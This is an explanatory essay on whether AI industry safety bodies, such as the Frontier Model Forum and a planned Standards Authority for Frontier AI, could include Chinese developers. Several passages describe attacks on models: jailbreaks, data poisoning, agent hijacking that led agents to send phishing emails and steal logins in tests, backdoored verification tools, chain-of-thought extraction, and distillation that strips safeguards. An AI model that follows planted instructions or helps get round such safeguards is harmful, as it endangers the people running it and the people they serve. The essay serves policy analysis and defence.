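# Can industry safety bodies include companies from rival states?

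## What is an industry safety body, and what does a member receive?

An industry safety body is an organisation of companies that sets safety standards, shares safety information or checks its members' practice. Nuclear operators, shipping companies and banks have run such bodies for decades. The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have had one since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them are planning another. The companies behind both are American. The question is whether such a body could also admit companies from a state that its members' governments treat as a rival, which for frontier AI mostly means China.

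Most industry safety bodies do some mix of five jobs. They write standards for how firms should test, secure and document dangerous products. They circulate warnings about threats and flaws, so that members can protect themselves against methods that have worked on others. They collect reports of incidents, and they pool research that no single company wants to pay for. Some also check their members through inspections, audits or tests, and can expel a company that falls short.

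What a member receives varies a lot with what the body does. Standards are usually made public, so an outsider who can read them loses only the chance to shape them. Much of the value of a warning comes from reaching defenders before the flaw is widely known, and non-members hear late or never. Incident reports fall in between, since a body can publish them without the names. When a body checks its members, each member lets outsiders examine how it works and receives a certificate to show customers and governments.

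An industry safety body has only the powers its members grant it, and its last resort is usually to expel a member. A regulator acts under a statute and can fine a company or keep a product off the market. In a treaty body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the members are states, and companies take part only through their governments. A lobby group tries to change what governments do. Some organisations fit more than one of these descriptions, including the one that AI companies now want to copy.

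### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the FMF's *Membership* page listed those six companies in June 2025. Executive director Chris Meserole runs the organisation under a board of members' representatives, and members' fees fund it. It is a non-profit of the type American tax law reserves for business associations, though it does no lobbying, according to the FMF's *Our mission*. Its work centres on severe risks to public safety and security from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

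A company must meet three criteria to join the Forum. First, it must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Second, it must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and supporting outside evaluations and independent research. Its internal safety reviews must also be able to delay or suspend a release. Third, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and funding them for at least three years.

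None of these criteria concern nationality, so a Chinese company could apply. The capability test requires a frontier model, which the Forum defines for membership purposes as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this definition to include more companies than the few at the very front, and a developer eight months behind the leaders would pass. The safety record is a harder test. The Forum calls its criteria "high level", so somebody has to judge whether an applicant's evidence is good enough, and the six American members hold the seats on the board.

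The main thing that membership buys is access to an agreement that all the member firms signed in March 2025. The Forum's earlier efforts had leaned on things members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several ways of breaking models' safeguards, for example, the Forum helped notify the right researchers at the other companies. Over the following year its staff worked with the members' experts and lawyers on what companies could tell each other in confidence, and under what legal protections. The result, which the Forum described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, covers three kinds of information:

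- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in models. These include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share the identity of potential attackers, the routes they use and the technical traces they leave.
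- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with the development of biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member receives only what the others choose to send, and the agreement keeps that information among member firms. If a member came from a rival state, the three kinds of information would differ greatly in how sensitive they were to share. Every member would want jailbreaks fixed, but a list of potential attackers might include people from the new member's own country.

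In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information of all three kinds in the first year, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They did so through a system that also protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law. The Forum had used the same channel to write guidance and build test datasets for handling dual-use prompts, which could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning an attack. The update is the Forum's account of its own work and contains no figures or worked cases. It is decent evidence that fierce competitors share sensitive material, but an outsider can't tell how much they share, how fast, or to what effect.

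According to the update, the Forum plans to produce more tools that are too sensitive for public release, which would widen the gap between what members and non-members have. It also plans to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It named no candidates and set no condition about where they come from. If the pilot works, a company could receive warnings without a vote, a board seat or a three-year commitment. The argument over rival states could then be more about who gets which information than about formal membership.

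The Frontier Model Forum does less on incidents and on checking its members. It published an issue brief on incident reporting and response in May 2026, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page. It examines companies' safety processes before admitting them, but none of its three stated mandates (best practices and standards, safety science, and information sharing) includes auditing members after they join.

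### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would do the checking. A month earlier, the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no set procedure. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

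The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses brokers and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a self-regulator, funded by its members' fees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to be a member.

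Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body that would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks and class any model that exceeds them as "Frontier-class". The developer would then hand the model over for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security matters. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Most of its board members would be independent, and Hassabis hoped it would be running before the end of 2026.

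Hassabis's framework could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin", and any organisation could earn the title of Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. But a Chinese developer that came under these rules would not automatically get a say in writing them. It would have to give an unreleased model to an American body that works with American government laboratories. In his essay, Hassabis says little about membership and does not promise the developer a board seat or other companies' warnings in return.

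Other laboratory heads wanted something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the head of OpenAI. It reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, noted that within days of Hassabis's essay the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, modeled on FINRA.

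The official route then stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, recounted in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. A draft executive order also failed to win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI said it would build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", and on 15 September confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body of the kind Hassabis had described. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, from unnamed sources, that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

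The fullest summary of that report is a Chinese-language article by 李 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. A unit of the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some of that work, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to do all of it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the plan still lacked enforcement powers, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the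 standards.

Who may join is undecided too. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most open-source developers, though a developer could be included later if one of its models crossed the capability threshold. That would probably leave out most Chinese developers at the start, because the leading ones tend to release their models openly, not because of their nationality. Still, of the six people 李 mentions as under discussion for the top posts, four have worked for the US government or advised it, including a former secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. The group had not yet approached some of the six.

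By October, the White House had given self-regulation some encouragement by releasing, with several leading companies, a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, interprets it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard. By early December, the three companies had not announced the launch of the Authority. If it does start without a government partner, the companies will choose its members, within the law. Under the federal version, Washington would have had a large say in that choice.

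### Rival states

A rival state is one that the home government of most members treats as a strategic competitor or adversary, whatever the companies think of each other. The label is relative, so in a body made up mainly of Chinese companies, the American ones would come from the rival state. Many foreign companies don't come from rival states, but they can still feel shut out for reasons unrelated to geopolitics. Canada is not a rival of the United States, yet The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

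The United States and China are the main case because each regards the other as its chief competitor in AI and both have companies building models at or near the frontier. China has several such companies, whereas Russia, also an American adversary, has none. In July 2026, a week after Hassabis published his plan, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the support it was gathering. The same newsletter reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had shocked the world with its model Kimi K3. A safety body that excludes companies like Moonshot would not cover some of the models it most needs to know about.

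American AI executives do not agree on what to do about this. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June, Amodei told heads of state that international cooperation on AI should exclude China, according to an unnamed source in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). He was talking about governments, access to models and trade in chips, so the remark doesn't establish how Anthropic would respond if a Chinese company applied to join the Forum. But it is in some tension with a framework that would cover models from any country.

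Whether such a body can include Chinese companies involves three questions that may have different answers. The first is whether the companies may join, which depends on the law, chiefly American export controls and antitrust rules, since the Forum's own criteria don't restrict nationality. The second is whether they would join. The present members could reject an applicant even if no law required it, and a Chinese company might not want to work under American rules, or might want its own government's approval first. The third is what they would receive. A full member votes and receives everything the body shares, while an associate takes part in only some activities. A company that receives draft standards and attends workshops has joined in a much more limited sense than one that receives its competitors' jailbreaks the week they are found.

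## Have Chinese and Western AI companies ever belonged to the same body?

Chinese and Western AI companies have belonged to the same body at least once. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, spent about two years in the Partnership on AI, an American-led group whose members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Since then, three Chinese developers have signed the same safety pledge as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 17 Chinese companies have signed a similar pledge in China. Members of the Frontier Model Forum now cooperate much more closely than companies have under any of these arrangements.

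### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 as its first member from China. The Partnership is broader than an industry safety body, since its members include nonprofits and research organisations as well as businesses. They work together on problems such as privacy and biased algorithms. When the Partnership announced that Baidu had joined, its executive director, Terah Lyons, said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation". The Partnership planned to add more Chinese members, both companies and civil society groups.

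Baidu received a place in the Partnership's three working groups, which covered AI and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fairness, transparency and accountability. Participants contributed to research projects that were supposed to produce policies, tools and principles for responsible AI. Members also agreed to uphold a set of tenets, which included protecting people's privacy and security. The Partnership called itself an open platform for discussion, and its announcement did not mention confidential warnings or inspections. In most of these meetings, companies probably shared nothing they would have minded making public.

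Baidu left the Partnership in 2020. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, the company cited financial constraints but said it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal. The plan to recruit other Chinese members had failed, and *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* noted that Baidu's departure left the group with none.

The evidence that Baidu left for political reasons is mostly the timing, since relations between the United States and China were getting worse in 2020, though money is also an odd reason for a company of its size to leave a discussion group. Baidu's membership shows that an American-led body could admit a Chinese company and work with it for two years, at a time when members had few secrets to exchange.

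### The Seoul commitments

The next joint undertaking came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul and got 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signing did not make the companies members of any body. The UK government called this a world first, with companies from the United States, China and the Middle East on one list. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad.

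The main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, a company had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also promised to test their models for severe threats, protect unreleased models from theft, and "work toward information sharing".

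The Frontier AI Safety Commitments created no channel for companies to share information with each other. Companies were to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Zhipu would report to the Chinese government and OpenAI to the US government, and neither company had to tell the other anything. This is probably part of why companies from rival states could sign the same document. Zhipu remained a signatory after the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items under US export rules.

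Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed by 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025). The American companies Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time, which brought the total to 20.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American evaluation nonprofit METR. Of the other 17 signatories, 12 had published one, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that counted. The Chinese record is therefore the worst of any country with several signatories, but three companies are a small sample, and Mistral, a leading European developer, did no better.

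Some of the evidence about Zhipu conflicts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. The next edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, lists the framework as unpublished, and its reviewers urged the company to produce one. The later entry is more likely to be right, since it matches METR's list and Zhipu had answered the institute's survey. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

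Publishing a framework doesn't prove much about safety either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published since Seoul and found their commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

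Still, the missing documents matter for membership, because companies usually meet the Frontier Model Forum's requirement for published risk guidelines with a safety framework. Zhipu has the longest record among Chinese developers of signing up to Western-led safety efforts, but based on the July evidence, it would probably fail this requirement regardless of its nationality, as would Mistral.

### China's own commitments

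Other Chinese companies had a chance to sign in Seoul. The organisers approached them before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer argued that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. In December 2024, seven months after the summit, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed a domestic document called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

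Two closely connected organisations run the scheme. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that China's industry ministry guides, led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced it. CAICT also has a central role in China's AI standards and safety evaluations, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI.

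Singer compared the Chinese text with the Seoul one and found wording so close, and in places identical, that the first was probably a direct inspiration for the second. The main points of comparison are these:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance and think tank under China's industry ministry |
| First signatories | 16 companies, one of them Chinese | 17 companies, all Chinese |
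| Testing for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | The core of the document | Much less prominent |
| Security | Protecting unreleased models and guarding against insiders | Fuller requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | A specific promise of suitable safety measures |

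The most important difference is over thresholds. A company that promises only to test its models can release them whatever the tests find. If it also publishes a threshold, everyone knows in advance when it should stop. Singer suggested that Beijing might have seen thresholds as too restrictive because it wanted AI to boost the economy, particularly after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had shaken confidence.

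Singer was nonetheless optimistic about the overlap. China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks later. Singer hoped more Chinese companies would do the same and sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

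The ministry's involvement could make the Chinese promises more significant than they look. Singer noted that an earlier pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, helped lay the foundations for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But that closeness to government also gives a Western safety body reason to be cautious about what a Chinese member might have to share with the government.

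A second round of the commitments followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions had launched around the time of the Paris summit, took over as host. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the revised version put slightly more weight on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the first round, was missing from the second.

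Chinese developers have mostly not joined Western governments' voluntary schemes either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the European Union's code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have taken no public position on it. These three also haven't submitted reports under the G7's transparency framework, though none of them is based in a G7 country. Meta and xAI, which are based in the United States, a G7 member, haven't reported either.

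### What Chinese developers disclose

Signing a pledge takes little effort, so what a company publishes about its models is a better guide to its habits. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised the results from a Reuters report. Of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine, or 1.1% of the total, had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

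These numbers are low, but they only measure what the companies published, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private. The count also gives every release equal weight, though a small variant of an existing model may not need its own safety report. The nine companies released 857 models, or about 95 each, so most can't have been new flagships, and some came out years before either pledge existed. Because the count covers only Chinese companies, it can't show how much better American ones do.

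The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough comparison on that last point. For risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review, its panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F, as did Mistral. The leading American companies are therefore ahead of the Chinese ones, at least in what outsiders can see. A safety body assessing a Chinese applicant would have to ask for its private test results, because the public record would rarely be enough.

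Practice may be changing at some companies. In August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, a model that was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it would wait two weeks before releasing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, so it could evaluate the model's safety further (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). Two weeks isn't long, but a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the right time to pause was before releasing them.

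### Contacts without membership

The most active exchanges in 2026 went through an intermediary, Concordia AI. In October, a delegation from the group visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the trip, based on reporting by Politico. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia, while Anthropic did not respond to questions about its own contacts.

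Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, described talks about Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. OpenAI's staff could have asked Chinese developers these questions directly if they had a shared forum.

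Concordia does not build frontier models, so it has no commercial secrets to lose and can't make commitments for Alibaba or DeepSeek. It is well placed to carry ideas between China and the West. Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by experts from many countries. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke at Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai that July, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. But an OpenAI engineer who attended the October briefing learned about Chinese safety work only in general terms, and nobody from a Chinese laboratory received a list of OpenAI's vulnerabilities.

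China has meanwhile founded its own international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Russia and Brazil are founding members, but the United States, Britain and the EU are not, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). It appears to be a treaty body rather than an industry one. The agreement describes it as "independent, intergovernmental", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), which mentions no role for companies in its account of the organisation's aims and structure.

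Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reported that in May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, similarly proposed a US-led organisation that countries including China could join. It would be like the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it would also be a treaty body, and it remains a proposal. The US and Chinese governments opened their own AI dialogue the same month.

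Views differ on which subjects such contacts could usefully cover. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the Shanghai conference in July, found Chinese regulators preoccupied with controlling content. It concluded that they would be more open to joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about humans losing control of AI. That may already be slightly out of date, since a September headline from Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had also flagged loss-of-control risks.

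On this record, Chinese and Western companies have discussed principles in the same working groups and signed the same public promises, and American laboratories have listened to a Chinese safety group. None of these arrangements gave a Chinese developer a Western competitor's unpublished warnings or let either side inspect the other's practice. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing sensitive information with each other to protect themselves against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) reported in April that they were worried about Chinese laboratories doing this.

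## Which safety information could rivals share without harming themselves?

One argument for sharing safety information with Chinese companies is that AI failures cross borders. A criminal in Ohio can download a model made in Beijing, and an attacker in either country can use a model to hack a hospital in the other. A safety standard also protects less if leading developers ignore it, because anyone who wants a model without safeguards can use one of theirs.

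Chinese models are close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, assessed GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capabilities about level with GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was about level with an Anthropic model that was four months old. If those gaps are typical, a rule that binds only American companies delays the spread of a dangerous capability by about half a year.

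Governments have shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Safety methods are harder to separate from capabilities in AI. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it behave better but can also make it more capable.

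### How well Chinese models resist attack

The best-known evidence that Chinese developers could use some help is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, released on 30 September 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) through 19 benchmarks. The two main security results are for R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models:

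- **Agent hijacking.** An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and a hijacker plants instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- **Jailbreaking.** When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.

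CAISI, which ran the tests, wasn't neutral. The White House had told it to compare American AI with that of adversaries, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so the tests left out any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service. But people who download the model don't get those filters either, and a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to attribute to a biased test.

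It is less clear that joining a safety body would have helped. The jailbreak was a common one, so DeepSeek could have learned about it without joining. The company lacked a defence, or a reason to spend money on one. A body that only circulated warnings would have supplied neither, but one that also shared methods for training models to refuse harmful requests might have helped.

Newer tests show that Chinese developers can improve in some respects without such a body. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much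 more often than the American models did. A joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Defences against hijacking are probably the best thing for American companies to share first. The leading Chinese developers mostly release their models openly, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove its tendency to refuse, so fixing a jailbreak won't stop a determined criminal. But the victim of a hijacking is the person running the agent, who has good reason to leave the defences in place. Sharing these defences would also help protect American businesses that use Chinese models.

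A Chinese member could also contribute information. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These flaws are in ordinary software that companies in both countries run, not in AI models. Zhipu also restricted the model's most sensitive exploit features to security partners it had vetted, so it has some practice in deciding who should see sensitive information.

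### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to work out what rivals could safely do together. The 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, and none of them lists a Chinese institution. They describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety research could backfire on a country:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
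- It could help the rival more than it helps the country itself, which matters most to whoever is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, would need details of that infrastructure.
- It could give a malicious partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

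They then judge how serious each risk would be in four areas of technical work:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | A more capable rival | Exposed secrets | An opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
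| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the easier areas for cooperation because the partners can agree beforehand on exactly what to check. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory using sensors with a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a partner could build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

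Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as safety frameworks, a shared definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights from theft. This area gets the lowest risk ratings because protocols mostly record what all the partners already know, and partners can write them without access to each other's models. The main danger is that governments and companies will push for standards that suit themselves.

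Shared infrastructure, such as computers and research software, is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips for safety research can also train a dangerous model. The risk depends on the type of infrastructure, though. The authors see little danger of leaking secrets through general testing software like Inspect, which the British institute developed.

Sharing evaluations could help a rival improve its models, though the American and British institutes have tested models together. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. A test of biological or cyber capabilities may also contain specialist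 knowledge, and someone trying to build a dangerous model could use its scores to check their progress.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on informed judgement rather than measurement, and some ratings depend on how the task is defined. They rate protocols as safe partly because they assume that partners will avoid topics that involve secrets. They acknowledge that evaluations would look safer too if partners stuck to subjects like bias. The framework has no separate category for commercial secrets, which competing companies worry about a great deal.

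A bigger limitation is that Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to study the benefits of cooperation in each area, so they can't establish which area is most worth pursuing, and they say they aren't trying to. Rivals can share common knowledge at almost no risk, but they also gain little from it. The Seoul commitments, which didn't require companies to tell each other anything, are an example of this low-risk, low-gain cooperation.

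### What this means for the Forum's warnings

Members of the Frontier Model Forum mostly exchange warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. These warnings are more urgent than research and carry the same four risks, but the risks vary a lot within each category of warning.

Vulnerabilities are the most promising category. A warning that someone has planted poisoned data on public websites would help every developer that collects data there and reveal almost nothing about the sender. A new jailbreak is riskier to share, because a recipient could use it against other members until they have all fixed it. The sender could wait to tell a Chinese company until the other members had protected their models, but then that company would get the warning late.

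Some jailbreaks would be risky to share even then. Developers often hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, partly because a competitor could train on it. A prompt that gets a model to reveal this reasoning could well count as a vulnerability under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but a rival could also use it to help copy the model.

The Forum's threat reports can include the names of suspected attackers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at several stages of their operations, from scouting targets to stealing data. A Chinese company that received a list of suspects could tip them off deliberately, or indirectly if its government asked to see the list. Cybersecurity groups have worried about such leaks for years.

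Criminal gangs are different because both countries want to stop them. Meserole also described fairly unskilled criminals who develop and sell ransomware written by AI, and Chinese and American companies could warn each other about them without much conflict of interest. Bucknall and colleagues cite a similar arrangement in which the two governments agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. But a company often won't know whether an attacker is a criminal or a spy at the time a warning would be most useful.

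Capabilities of concern are the hardest category. A company could tell the others that its model can now help with a dangerous step in making a biological weapon, and recommend that they test for it. That would give a responsible rival time to prepare safeguards. Sharing the prompts and the test itself would be much more dangerous, for the same reasons that evaluations are risky to share. But without them, the rival may not be able to check the claim. Even the warning alone would reveal that the capability is within reach.

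This suggests that members could warn a rival about poisoned data, hijacking methods, criminal groups and jailbreaks they had already fixed, if the law allowed it. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, so even exchanges among American companies raise legal questions. The Forum would also need someone to sort the warnings, and a sorting mistake could expose a member's secrets.

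### When possible members are also targets

The strongest argument against admitting Chinese companies is that the Forum's members already use it to defend themselves against some of those companies. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Forum. The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed its participation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

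The Frontier Model Forum had set out the safety argument for this work that February in a brief, *Adversarial Distillation*. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A company that copies a model's coding skills may end up with a model that is good at hacking but has learned little about when to refuse. The Forum objects to what it calls adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and breaks the developer's terms. It does not object to distillation within a company, or to training on an open model whose licence permits it.

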